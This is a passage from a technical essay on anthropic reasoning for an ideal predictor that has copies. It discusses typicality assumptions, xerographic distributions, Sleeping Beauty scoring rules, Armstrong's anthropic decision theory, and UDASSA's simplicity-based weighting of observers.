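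Azhar and colleagues reply that the PSLI never compares us with Jovians, since it covers only observers in the same subjective state. They also change the parable to show that assuming we are typical can be a sensible reason to doubt that a hidden population exists. Their "jovians" are people on Earth with an undetectable gene. On theory A, 100 billion people carry the gene and 100 million don't. On theory B, there are only 100 million people and nobody carries it. Suppose I catch jovian flu, and my doctor, who strongly favours A, gives me a drug that cures carriers in three days but gives everyone else a painful rash for a month. I get the rash, which had a probability of 1/1,001 on theory A and 1 on theory B. If the doctor was 99% sure of A, he should now be only 9% sure.

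The arithmetic is right, but as with Bostrom's two rival theories, the conclusion depends on whether the doctor already took my existence into account in arriving at 99%. If not, SIA would first multiply A's odds by 1,001, because A has 1,001 times as many people in my position before the treatment. The rash would then return the odds to their starting value, as finding the Sun in Marochnik's band did.

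### At least one copy of our data

Azhar and colleagues use the name "Principle of Required Certainty" for the view that we may use only the certain fact that our data occur at least once. Hartle and Srednicki illustrate the view with a universe that goes through a series of cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. The colours might stand for two temperatures of the background radiation. Each cycle has a probability p of containing observers, who see its colour correctly. If a theory makes R of the cycles red, then

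P(somebody sees red) = 1 − (1 − p)^R

This is Neal's rule, applied to the records of humanity instead of one person's memories. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, and that all of them are red under one theory but only 10 are red under another. If p is one in a million, our seeing red favours the all-red theory by about 100 to 1. If p is 1/2, somebody is almost certain to see red under either theory, so our seeing red barely changes the odds, even though 99% of the observers in the second theory's universe see blue.

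Azhar and colleagues argue that science would be impossible on these terms, and illustrate this with a textbook problem. One urn holds two white balls and eight black, and another holds eight white and two black. Someone chooses an urn at random and draws a white ball from it. The probability that the ball came from the first urn should fall from 1/2 to 1/5. But if we learn only that the chosen urn contains a white ball, the probability stays at 1/2, because we already knew that both urns do.

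This is a little unfair, because Hartle and Srednicki include in the data who drew the ball, when and where. If the draw happens only once in the universe, the probability that it produces a white ball is 20% with the first urn and 80% with the second, so their rule also gives the first urn a probability of 1/5. The result changes when the universe contains exact copies of the person drawing. Suppose there are ten, who all have the same kind of urn and draw independently. The probability that at least one draws a white ball is 89% with the first kind of urn and practically 100% with the second, so the probability of the first kind falls only from 50% to 47%. What we learn from an experiment would then depend on how many duplicates of the experimenter live in distant parts of the universe.

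The same reply partly answers the coin-flipping example of Azhar and colleagues. If a million people each toss a fair coin 20 times, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them gets 20 heads. We still assume that we are very unlikely to be that person, and without this assumption we could predict only that any number of heads is possible. Hartle and Srednicki can accept this assumption for an ordinary crowd, because people have different names and a named person has about a one in a million chance of getting 20 heads, but they can't justify it this way for a million exact duplicates.

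Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, objects more formally that a theory's probabilities for all the possible sets of data should add up to 1. In the example with p at 1/2, the theory with 10 red cycles gives a probability of nearly 1 that somebody sees red and nearly 1 that somebody sees blue, which add up to almost 2. This objection is decisive for a predictor, because a predictor can't forecast both colours with near certainty. Page accepts, however, that a theory isn't wrong just because it makes us atypical.

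### Xerographic distributions

In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle themselves acknowledge that the "at least once" rule can't discriminate between theories of a very large universe. Their remedy is to add an assumption about which copy of the data is ours. Suppose a theory T implies that there are N copies. A xerographic distribution, ξ, named after photocopying, gives each copy i a probability ξi of being us. The probability that we will next see red is then

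P(red, given T and ξ) = the sum of ξi × P(copy i sees red, given T)

In *The Xerographic Distribution*, Srednicki and Hartle (2010) call the uniform distribution, with every ξi equal to 1/N, the simplest and most obvious choice. But the theory T doesn't imply it, even if T is fully deterministic. They therefore test T and ξ together, as a "framework", and if its predictions fail, one may replace either part. They see no fundamental reason to always keep the uniform distribution and replace the theory instead. They use this freedom mainly to assume that we are not Boltzmann brains.

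It can also rescue a theory that fits the data badly. In a version of the 1,000-cycle example, each cycle contains exactly one observer, and we see red. The all-red theory and the theory with 10 red cycles have equal priors, and so do two xerographic distributions. On one distribution we are equally likely to be any observer, and on the other we are equally likely to be any observer who sees red.

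| Theory | We are typical of | Probability of red | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All red | all observers | 1 | 33.2% |
| All red | those who see red | 1 | 33.2% |
| 10 red | all observers | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 10 red | those who see red | 1 | 33.2% |

With only the first distribution, the theory with 10 red cycles would fall from 50% to 1%. With both, it falls only to 34%, because we may assume that we are among the 1% of its observers who see red. Srednicki and Hartle compare the same two distributions in *Science in a Very Large Universe* and remark that the second "trivially" explains our data better.

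Azhar and colleagues conclude that almost any theory of a large enough universe could survive in this way. It could also predict almost anything. Someone could make it predict a background temperature of 5 degrees, with everything else as we see it, by assuming that we are wherever that happens. Azhar had earlier defended xerographic distributions. In *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, Azhar (2016) found in simplified models that assumptions about typicality change how many kinds of dark matter we should expect to detect, but that different frameworks can predict the same number, so we could not identify the right framework by detecting that number.

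A defender can reply that the rescue works only if one chooses the distribution to suit the data. Suppose that before looking, we give equal priors to 1,000 xerographic distributions, each of which places us in a different cycle. On the second theory only 10 of them lead to red, so red has a probability of 1/100 and the rescue fails. More generally, a weighted mixture of xerographic distributions is itself a xerographic distribution. For an ideal predictor, testing them is therefore the same as learning which copy it is, and the result depends on the priors given to the distributions.

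When priors are based on program length, rescuing a theory by favouring certain observers usually lowers its prior by about as much as it improves its fit to the data. A distribution that singles out observers with one particular million-bit record has to contain that record. Hutter's penalty for specifying an observer's location similarly prevents the counting program from explaining everything. The penalty for a rescue is small only when the favoured observers have a short description, such as "those who see red".

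The disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. Srednicki and Hartle concede in *Science in a Very Large Universe* that every laboratory experiment relies on typicality. In a large universe, chance will mislead a few of the many identical experiments that measure some constant, and each experimenter assumes that theirs isn't one of them. No known feature distinguishes the misled experiments, so experimenters have no basis for a different assumption. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015), which Hartle wrote with Thomas Hertog, explicitly assumes the uniform distribution throughout.

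### Hats and clones

Hartle and Srednicki also wrote that no observations support the idea that we are typical. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) replies that anyone can gather such evidence in minutes by comparing their personal details with figures for the world's population. Such a comparison could show at most that someone is a typical human in those respects, and it isn't evidence about observers elsewhere.

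Azhar and colleagues accept that we can't observe whether we are typical in the universe, but they defend assuming that we are by counting how many people succeed with that assumption. They borrow an example from Vilenkin's *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011). You arrive at a meeting where the organisers put a white or black hat on every guest. There are no mirrors, but you can see that 80% of the people around you have white hats and 20% have black. You must bet £100 on the colour of your own. If all the guests assume that they are typical and bet on white, 80% of them win. If they toss a coin instead because they don't know whether they are typical, about half win. This result challenges the premise that typicality is no better motivated than atypicality, without assuming anything about how the organisers assigned the hats.

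Azhar and colleagues add that after 20 such meetings, 99.7% of the guests who always bet on white will be ahead. This assumes that the organisers assign the hats afresh each time. If they always gave the black hats to the same fifth of the guests, those guests would lose every bet. A defender of xerographic distributions can also point out that the guests see the proportions of hats, whereas rival cosmological theories imply different proportions.

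The cloning case is a direct argument against the selection fallacy and needs no assumption about fresh assignments. While someone sleeps, experimenters make five clones and destroy the original. They number the clones from 1 to 5 in order of creation, then give each a second number from 1 to 5 by a fair random shuffle. The clones wake in identical rooms and can't see either number. If only a random process can justify probabilities, a clone may assign a probability of 1/5 to each possible value of its shuffled number, but not to each possible value of its creation number.

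Each clone bets on both numbers, losing $1 for a wrong guess and winning $10 for a right one. The experimenters then repeat the procedure on every clone, and after 100 rounds there are 5^100 clones. A clone profits from its bets on either type of number if at least 10 of those 100 guesses are right. If all the clones make the same guess in each round, 99.77% of them profit from the bets on creation numbers, and the same share profit from the bets on randomised numbers. The shares are equal because each possible sequence of 100 numbers occurs exactly once among the clones' creation numbers and once among their randomised numbers. If the experimenters revealed both sequences but labelled them only X and Y, the clones could not work out which was which, even by pooling all their records.

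The two bets still differ. The shuffle gives me a 1/5 chance of each randomised number whichever clone I am, so I don't need a xerographic distribution to calculate it. For creation numbers, the 1/5 is itself a xerographic distribution. A defender can therefore agree that 99.77% of the clones profit and still insist that "I will probably profit" needs a further assumption. Azhar and colleagues present the PSLI as an assumption. They support it with a simplified model of an experiment, in which far more observers reach correct conclusions if they assume they are typical than if they assume they are atypical in one particular way. The clone example counts against the stronger claim, made in 2007, that this assumption is a fallacy. If every clone were sure of being number 1 in every round, none would have a reason for it, and only one in 5^100 would be right.

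Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability crisis in early universe cosmology*, doubts that ignorance about which observer one is can justify equal probabilities. In the physics of gases, the case for giving equal probabilities to equal ranges of states depends on how the gas moves among those states over time, and nothing comparable moves us among observers. Smeenk also cites the philosopher John Norton, who holds that having no reason to favour one possibility over another is not the same as giving them equal probabilities. A cosmologist who agrees can decline to give a number, but an ideal predictor has to forecast the next bit. When its copies are about to see different things, any forecast commits it to some division of probability among them.

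### Balls, wolves and robots

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that nothing in these puzzles is special to observers. In a story that Bostrom takes from John Leslie, three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 people receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald but don't know which century it is, SSA gives the later one a probability of 5,000/5,003. Burock replaces the people with green balls. You have one ball, which came from a group of either three or 5,000, and the same reasoning gives the same answer. In both cases, the difficulty is that nobody has specified how the selection was made.

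Statisticians' answers to such problems depend on how the observation is made. If a forest contains a pack of 5 wolves and a pack of 10, and you spot a wolf at random, the probability that it belongs to the larger pack is 2/3. But if there is only one pack, equally likely to have 5 wolves or 10, and someone is certain to show you a wolf from it, the probability that the pack has 10 wolves stays at 1/2. Burock thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher's case is like the second one, because the universe already has one size or the other and you were certain to observe yourself in it. Supporters of SIA can deny that you were certain to exist in either universe, so the comparison only restates their disagreement with SSA.

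Burock also argues that if "I" refers to something irreducibly subjective, physical theories can't give a probability to "I observe red". If it refers to a physical system, he argues, ordinary statistics can handle it without a special principle. He imagines two robots that start up on different floors of a library. One finds a map marked "You are here" and stores the position in its model of itself. A programmer could explain everything it has learned without mentioning subjectivity.

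Much of this suits an ideal predictor. Azhar and colleagues already count any physical thing that records and uses information as an observer, and Hutter's observer is a video camera. But the robot's problem comes before it finds the map. If both robots have the same memories and see the same shelves, each can know which floors the two robots are on and still have to decide how much probability to give to its being on each floor. Having a variable in which to store the answer doesn't determine what those probabilities should be.

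Burock objects that outcomes nobody can tell apart should count as one. But if 600 of the thousand people with Bob's memories are about to see red and 400 blue, a predictor that treats them all as one person can't forecast the color. The people are in different places, so a predictor that knows the world can count them, just as someone can count balls that feel alike in a bag. Burock is right that their being observers is no special reason to weight them equally. The weights for balls depend on how someone draws them from the bag, and there is no such draw to set the weights for observers.

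## What counts as predicting well when the predictor has copies

If no draw sets the weights, one could try choosing the weights that give the most accurate forecasts. The logarithmic loss measures accuracy for one predictor reading one string. When a predictor has copies, each copy has its own loss, and the best forecast depends on how one combines those losses.

In *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, Kierland and Monton (2003) work this out for Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. They use a quadratic score, the squared difference between a forecast and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Like the logarithmic loss, this score is "proper", meaning that forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

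### Total error and average error

Beauty can't tell her awakenings apart, so she gives heads the same probability, x, at each of them. Her error is (1 − x)² at the single awakening under heads, and x² at each of the two under tails. Let a be the weight we put on errors under heads and b the weight on errors under tails. Both weights include the coin's probability of 1/2.

Expected error = a(1 − x)² + bx²

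The derivative, −2a(1 − x) + 2bx, is zero when x = a/(a + b). With the logarithmic loss, the expected error is −a log x − b log(1 − x), which is also smallest at this x.

If we add up the errors at every awakening, a is 1/2 and b is 1/2 × 2 = 1, so the best forecast is 1/3. If we instead average the errors within each world, the second tails awakening adds nothing to b, so both weights are 1/2 and the best forecast is 1/2.

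| Probability of heads | Total error, quadratic | Average error, quadratic | Total loss in bits | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The total therefore leads to SIA's answer, and the average to SSA's with Beauty's awakenings as the reference class.

Kierland and Monton give a reason for each goal. Beauty may want all her opinions to be accurate, which is a reason to minimise total error, or she may care only about the opinion she has now. Since she doesn't know which awakening this is, they take the average over her awakenings as the best estimate of that opinion's error. They think either goal is permissible.

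But they accept only 1/2 when the coin decides whether God makes a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth, because she shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to make someone else's more accurate. They add that the reasoning behind 1/3 has strange results elsewhere. Suppose that, on some theory, the world splits into a billion copies every second. Someone who favours worlds with more copies would grow more confident in this theory each second, until they were almost certain of it.

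But caring only about her own accuracy doesn't lead Beauty to the average without a further assumption. To estimate the error of her own opinion, she needs probabilities for being the only Beauty, the original with a duplicate, and the duplicate. Taking the average means using 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If she used 1/3 for each and still cared only about her own accuracy, her best forecast for heads would be 1/3. Either way, her best forecast under a proper score is the probability of heads she started with.

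The average also causes a problem when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Kierland and Monton say that she should then give heads 1/2 on either goal, because she hears this news at exactly one awakening however the coin landed. But if the Monday awakening under tails keeps its halved weight from the average, the best forecast for heads is 2/3, which was David Lewis's answer. Kierland and Monton find 2/3 implausible, so they restore the full weight and accept that Beauty doesn't update by Bayes' theorem.

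In another of their variants, Beauty wears blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other, and doesn't know which comes first. She wakes in blue. They hold that nothing essential has changed, but this depends on which awakenings one averages over. An awakening in blue is certain under tails and has probability 1/2 under heads. If only the blue awakenings count, a is 1/4 and b is 1/2, so the best forecast is 1/3. To get 1/2, one must include the red awakenings, although Beauty can see that she isn't in one. The average therefore needs a reference class, just as SSA does.

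### The error of one marked copy

A third target counts the error of one marked copy and ignores the others. The result depends on the mark. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, discusses a version of the problem with two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. Both are created if a coin lands tails, but only one of them, chosen with equal probability, is created if it lands heads.

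| Marked copy | a | b | Best probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Monday awakening | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The Tuesday awakening | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| An awakening picked at random in each world | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Snow White | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

This target needs a rule that marks a copy in each world, and a way to treat worlds where the rule finds nobody. The table assumes that such worlds add no error. The predictor doesn't need to know whether it is the marked copy, since Beauty can aim to make her Monday forecast accurate even if today is Tuesday. But if the rule is supposed to mark "me", the predictor needs a probability for which copy that is, which is the question it began with.

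How a forecast is scored matters even when the world is fully known. Of the thousand people with Bob's memories, 600 are about to see red. Using either their total score or their average score leads to a forecast of 60%, because the number of people is fixed. Scoring only one particular person leads to a forecast of 0% or 100%, depending on whether that person is about to see red.

### The fraction of observers who are right

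Azhar and colleagues defend the PSLI by arguing that it maximizes the expected fraction of observers who are correct. Their first appendix describes a simplified experiment in which we know which universe is real. Many observers in the same subjective state measure a quantity that has the same value everywhere, and their results scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1%. Some observers assume that they are typical, while others assume that their own results tend to be 10% too high and correct for this. An observer in the first group has a 95% chance of estimating the value to within 2%, compared with about three in a million billion for an observer in the second.

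This argument gives every observer's success the same weight. Because the universe is known, it makes no difference whether we total those successes or average them, but the argument does depend on no copy being singled out. If the only copy that counted were one whose measurement happened to be 10% too high, the second group's method would be better.

Counting correct guesses also isn't enough to produce a forecast. If all thousand people with Bob's memories guess red, 60% of them are right, and no other shared rule does better. But that count gives them no reason to say "60%" instead of "certainly red". Kierland and Monton similarly reject a score based on the plain difference between forecast and truth, because it rewards people for moving their forecasts to 0 or 1. Averaging a proper score over the thousand people does favor a forecast of 60%.

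When the universe isn't known, "the expected fraction who are right" can mean two things. Suppose Beauty's coin lands heads 60% of the time, and she wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Each time she wakes, she guesses how the coin landed. In 100 runs there will be about 60 awakenings after heads and 80 after tails. She is therefore right at 57% of all awakenings if she always guesses tails, and at 43% if she always guesses heads. But the average fraction of correct guesses per run is 40% if she always guesses tails and 60% if she always guesses heads.

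The PSLI gives tails a probability of 57%, which agrees with the first count, the total. An expected fraction, read literally, is the second count, which favours heads. The second appendix of Azhar and colleagues, which covers unknown universes, relies on the numbering argument rather than a score to choose between the two counts. For Beauty, that argument means returning to the coin's own odds when she hears that it is Monday. Together with equal chances for Monday and Tuesday under tails, this assumption produces the total's weights, so the accuracy argument doesn't support those weights independently.

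### Bets without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory determines what the copies should do without using self-locating probabilities. It keeps the ordinary probability of each world, here 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The right decision also depends on how the copies value one another's gains and how their choices are linked.

Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Her two awakenings under tails are identical, so they either both buy or both refuse. If she adds up the gains at every awakening, her expected gain at a price of x is

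1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average gain in each world, it is

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x

and she should buy below £1/2. These are the prices one would expect from people who give heads probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2.

Beauty can make this calculation on Sunday and commit herself to the result. Where no earlier Beauty exists to commit, Armstrong assumes that how a problem came about does not matter if the choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. He also finds that selfishness between copies is ambiguous. A Snow White who cares only about Snow White will pay up to £2/3. If she also cares about whoever exists when there is only one person, she will pay at most £1/2.

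For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices they can make. A linking is self-confirming if the agents' choices make it true whenever both believe it. For identical agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" isn't. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then makes the choice with the highest expected value.

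The number of awakenings should enter the calculation only once. If Beauty first raises the probability of tails to 2/3 and then also counts both linked purchases, she will pay up to £4/5. At a price of 75p she would lose an average of 12.5p per experiment. A forecaster who made the same mistake would give heads a probability of 1/5. A top price of £2/3 doesn't show what Beauty believes, because she could be giving tails 2/3 and counting one purchase, or giving it 1/2 and counting both.

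The problem of the reference class reappears as a question about whom Beauty cares for. If she averages over other people as well as her own awakenings, the most she will pay rises towards £2/3 as the number of other people grows. With two others it is 60p, which matches the 2/5 probability of heads that SSA gives when her reference class includes the Prince's two awakenings.

Other valuations give other answers. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, replaces money with chocolate. At each awakening, Beauty can choose to receive a piece if the coin landed heads, or to receive one with an independent probability p. Someone might think that eating the same chocolate twice, and forgetting it each time, is no better than eating it once. The first option provides the experience at least once with probability 1/2, and the second with probability

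1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

The two are equal when p is about 0.38, or 1/3 if two pieces are exactly twice as good as one. Matolcsi concludes that in such cases we should ask about a specific bet instead of a probability.

Armstrong explains two older puzzles by what the agent values. A Presumptuous Philosopher who values the winnings of all his copies should bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, because a correct bet there pays out to many more copies. A selfish one should bet at even odds. Something like the Doomsday argument appears if a person values average welfare. Suppose one coupon pays £1 if humanity survives and another pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads, and each event has probability 1/2. If there will be 100 trillion people with survival and 100 billion without it, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much to this person. They bet as if they expected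 extinction because a pound adds less to average welfare when there are more people.

The later essay *anthropic probabilities answering different questions* is less critical of probabilities. It considers a thought experiment in which either a universe with one copy of you or a universe with many is repeatedly created. SIA, SSA and non-indexical conditioning each give the correct long-run frequency for a different question about these universes, and the decision problem determines which question is relevant.

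### Weights as degrees of concern

One can also reinterpret probabilities as values. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists several accounts of probability, including the view that all possible worlds are real and a world's probability is how much one cares about it. If we extend this view to observers, the dispute over Sleeping Beauty becomes one about values rather than facts. People who answer 1/3 care equally about every awakening, while those who answer 1/2 have a fixed amount of concern for each world and divide it among the awakenings there.

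This is harder to accept when the weights differ between identical people in the same world. Suppose Bob and a duplicate of him are in identical rooms. Someone who cares nine times as much about the man in the first room would let the other man suffer for eight hours to spare the first man one hour of the same pain. A person could have this preference, but it would be arbitrary, because both men are equally real and their pain feels the same. The preference is just as strange when it is self-interested. If Bob adopted these weights without knowing which room he was in, and then found himself in the second, the low weight would hardly make him mind his own pain less.

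Caring about some copies more than others is easier to defend when the weights reflect a physical difference. In the many-worlds interpretation, the components of the wavefunction have different sizes, and someone could care about branches in proportion to their Born-rule weights. Weights based on the length of the shortest program that picks out each person are harder to defend this way, because they depend partly on the choice of universal machine.

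### A predictor with no other preferences

Armstrong's method depends on what the copies value, and a pure predictor values only accuracy. The agent in his examples most like a predictor is devoted to a single cause. It pays up to £2/3 because the money from both purchases goes to that cause. One could treat accuracy as the predictor's cause, but errors, unlike money, don't have to be added up. Minimizing total error in the world and minimizing error per forecast are both single causes, but the first leads to 1/3 and the second to 1/2.

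Betting losses can't settle what counts as predicting well either. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* describes a game in which a coin flip determines whether someone is copied, and one of the copies later dies. The essay's Solomonoff predictor assigns a 50% probability to being uncopied, both before and after the death. It accepts three deals in chocolate bars that each look good at the time. Together, the deals leave an uncopied person with no gain and the two copies with losses of 0.9 and 0.3 bars.

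One commenter replies that a predictor who updates on having survived should raise the probability of being uncopied to 2/3, and would then refuse the last deal. Another points out that Solomonoff induction only predicts sensory data, so the game needs further assumptions about what the players want. The second reply is more general. A predictor that doesn't care about chocolate can't treat losing it as a reason to change its forecasts.

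In a 2015 update to *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik suggests that you should think of yourself as all of your copies at once and use only the ordinary prior probabilities of worlds. This suits an agent whose copies act together. But the thousand people with Bob's memories will, between them, see both red and blue. The predictor already knows this and still has to give a probability for the next bit.

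A predictor's users could supply the missing preference. If they act on every copy's forecast and each error does them equal harm, they should want the lowest total error. If they consult one copy at random in whichever world is real, they should want the lowest average error. An ideal predictor without users has no such guidance, and it also has trouble using total error. With a prior based on program length, the expected number of copies is infinite, which was also the problem with SIA. Almost any forecast then has an infinite expected total error, so the predictor can't use the total to choose between forecasts. Armstrong's agents can avoid a similar problem if there is a limit to how much they can value any outcome, but for a predictor such a limit would be another preference that doesn't follow from the goal of accuracy. The predictor could instead give each copy a fixed weight, with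 the weights adding up to a finite number.

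## Weighting observers by how simply they can be described

UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", is a proposal for weights of this kind. The idea comes from the everything-list, a mailing list about the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. In *possibilities for I and Q*, posted there, Dai (1998) compared several ways of spreading probability over observer-moments.

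One option is to give each observer-moment the full weight that its world has under the universal distribution. This resembles SIA, and Dai discarded it because simple worlds with enormous numbers of observers would get nearly all the probability. Another option, which resembles SSA, is to divide each world's weight by the number of observer-moments in it. Both options require every world to contain a finite number of observers and depend on what counts as an observer. Dai also considered encoding each observer-moment as a bit string and applying the universal distribution to the string itself, an approach that became UDASSA.

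Under the absolute self-selection assumption in Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, you regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. The universal distribution determines each moment's weight in the draw, so moments with short descriptions are more likely, and so are moments that many programs produce.

Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, proposed the same thing and then recognised it as Dai's idea. Christiano notes that people usually apply a preference for simplicity to universes and then need a separate rule for the observers in them. UDASSA applies the preference directly to experiences.

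### Reading an experience out of a universe

Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, explains how a universe contributes to the weight of an experience. Imagine scanning a man's brain while he eats chocolate ice cream and listens to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony on his thirtieth birthday. We remove everything irrelevant from the scan until only the pattern that makes up the experience is left. A universe contributes to this pattern's weight if an interpretation program can read the pattern out of it. If the universe's program has n bits and the interpretation program has m bits, the contribution is

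2^−(n + m)

The experience's total weight is the sum of these contributions. The two programs correspond to Hutter's q and s, but Hutter's observer has a record of everything it has seen, while this string covers only a single moment.

Under the formula, a crystal also adds almost nothing to the weight of an experience. Its atoms vibrate in so many ways that one can match any pattern by choosing which vibrations to count, which raises the old puzzle of whether every crystal has every experience. But the list of chosen vibrations would be about as long as the experience itself, like the address in Hutter's counting program.

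Finney estimates that locating a brain in the visible universe takes about 300 bits, close to Hutter's figure for coordinates, and that the whole interpretation program might need fewer than 1,000. The second estimate looks optimistic, because the program has to recognise neurons firing from events far smaller than an atom. But Finney expects a direct description of the experience to take at least gigabytes, so even a million-bit interpretation program would be much shorter.

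Larger and slower brains can be located with shorter descriptions, so they get more weight. Finney tentatively accepts this and adds that moving one's mind to a tiny, very fast computer might therefore be like taking a large risk of dying.

These estimates leave out the many-worlds interpretation. Finney feared that locating an experience among so many branches would take an address far longer than the experience itself. An extraction program can avoid most of this length by using random bits to choose a branch according to the Born rule. The number of bits needed to specify an experience is then minus the logarithm of the total probability of the branches that contain it, so quantum events that left no trace in the observer's brain add nothing. A general result limits the remaining length. If a program produces strings at random, the chance is at most 2^−c that it produces one with a description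 more than c bits shorter than minus the logarithm of that string's probability. For a typical observer, then, branching can't make a description that goes through a universe vastly longer than a direct one.

### Two assumptions about the shortest programs

To get any answers from UDASSA, its supporters usually assume that the shortest programs for our experiences first simulate a world and then extract an observer from it. They also assume that separate parts of the program do these two jobs, so we can hold the simulation part fixed and compare only the lengths of the extraction parts.

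Finney strongly suspects that programs of this sort contribute most of our weight, because each part can be short. But the shortest program might instead simulate something much smaller than our universe. A commenter on Christiano's essay asks whether all of general relativity and quantum mechanics is really implicit in the mental state of an ancient thinker such as Socrates. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, accepts that the shortest program may not simulate the universe at all for a small animal with very few neurons, because the animal's experience may contain less information than the program that would find it in the universe.

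The assumption is safer for a predictor with a long record. Each new observation that physics can predict makes the record longer without making the description of the physics longer, so describing the record by way of a universe eventually becomes shorter than describing it directly. A single observer-moment contains only what the observer perceives and remembers at that moment, so it doesn't keep growing in this way.

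The assumption that physics and coordinates are separate parts of the program can also fail, because a program could read the code for its physics a second time as a set of coordinates. If coordinates normally take 330 bits and the instruction to reuse the code takes 20, one arbitrary place in the universe gets 2^310 times the usual weight. Such exceptions must be rare, however the program combines physics and coordinates, because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits. Out of N places, fewer than N/2^k can therefore have a description more than k bits shorter than log2 N.

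### What the copies add up to

Suppose two worlds have equally long programs, but one contains more observers with exactly my data. All the programs that print my data count, so each world's final weight is its prior weight times the sum of 2^−L over its observers with my data, where L is the length of an observer's extraction program. Whether the world with more of these observers gets more weight depends on how the extraction program selects one of them.

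A program that locates an observer might search the world for everyone who fits some description, list the N matches and read log2 N bits to choose one. Each match then has a weight of 1/N, so the total is 1 however many copies there are, as it is under SSA when everyone in the reference class has my data. For Sleeping Beauty, this gives the heads awakening a probability of 1/2 and each tails awakening 1/4.

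The program might instead locate the observer by coordinates. In two worlds of the same size, coordinates take the same number of bits, c, regardless of how many copies there are. N copies then have a total weight of N × 2^−c, so the weight of a world's observers increases in proportion to the number of copies, as under SIA. Each of Beauty's awakenings then has a probability of 1/3.

A third method numbers the observers and gives smaller numbers shorter codes. The program must detect where the number ends, so the code must be self-delimiting. One such code writes the number in binary and puts one zero in front for each digit after the first. It encodes 1 as 1, 2 as 010, 3 as 011 and 4 as 00100.

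| Observers | Bits for each | Weight of each | Total weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 | 7/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 | 15/16 |

Extra copies of an observer add less and less weight. A world with one copy has a total weight of 1/2 and a world with a trillion copies has a total weight of almost 1, so the larger world is favored by only about two to one. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the single awakening after heads has a weight of 1/2 and the two awakenings after tails have weights of 1/2 and 1/8, so the probability of heads is 4/9.

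| How the program selects an observer | Sleeping Beauty: heads | A trillion copies against one |
|---|---|---|
| From a list, with log2 N bits | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| At the same cost in both worlds | 1/3 | a trillion to 1 |
| With a self-delimiting number | 4/9 | 2 to 1 |

People sometimes give odds of about 28 to 1 for the trillion copies, but this figure assumes a code too short to be self-delimiting. It comes from describing observer number i in exactly log2 i bits, which gives that observer a weight of 1/i. A trillion such weights add up to about 28, and the total would grow without limit as more observers were added, which no self-delimiting code allows.

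The same restriction caps how far UDASSA can favour crowded worlds. No extraction program is the beginning of another, so in any one world their weights add up to at most 1, however many copies there are. If finding the only observer in the small world takes c bits, the large world's advantage is at most 2^c. If a 15-bit instruction means "take the only observer", the advantage is at most about 33,000 to 1. The cap is very loose in a realistic universe, where finding any observer takes hundreds of bits.

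When UDASSA locates observers by coordinates, it favours worlds with a higher density of observers like me, regardless of their total number. In Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher, it therefore matters why one theory has a trillion times as many observers as the other. If its universe is a trillion times larger and equally crowded, coordinates need 40 more bits, so each observer's weight is about a trillion times smaller and the theories remain equally likely. If its universe is the same size but a trillion times more crowded, the philosopher is right to favour it.

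### Why Sleeping Beauty gets two answers

Writers on the online forum LessWrong disagree about whether Solomonoff induction gives Beauty a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 for heads. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* argues that it gives 1/2, because someone who has been copied needs an extra bit to say which copy they are. Issa Rice works out both answers on the wiki page *UDASSA* but doesn't know which calculation is right. If all three awakenings are equally complex, the probability of heads is 1/3. If one bit specifies the coin and tails needs a second bit for the day, then two of the four two-bit strings belong to heads, and the probability is 1/2.

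A commenter on *Down with Solomonoff Induction* shows that the effect of copying a person on their total weight depends on the surroundings. Suppose the universe contains one person and an immense number of paperclips. The shortest way to find the person is to search for something that isn't a paperclip. If someone copies the person, the search has two results, and choosing between them takes another bit. Now suppose the universe is full of varied things, so that coordinates are the shortest way to find anybody. Copying the person then creates a second place to point to without lengthening the description of the first. If a fair coin decides whether the person is copied, the probability of having been copied is 1/2 in the first universe and 2/3 in the second.

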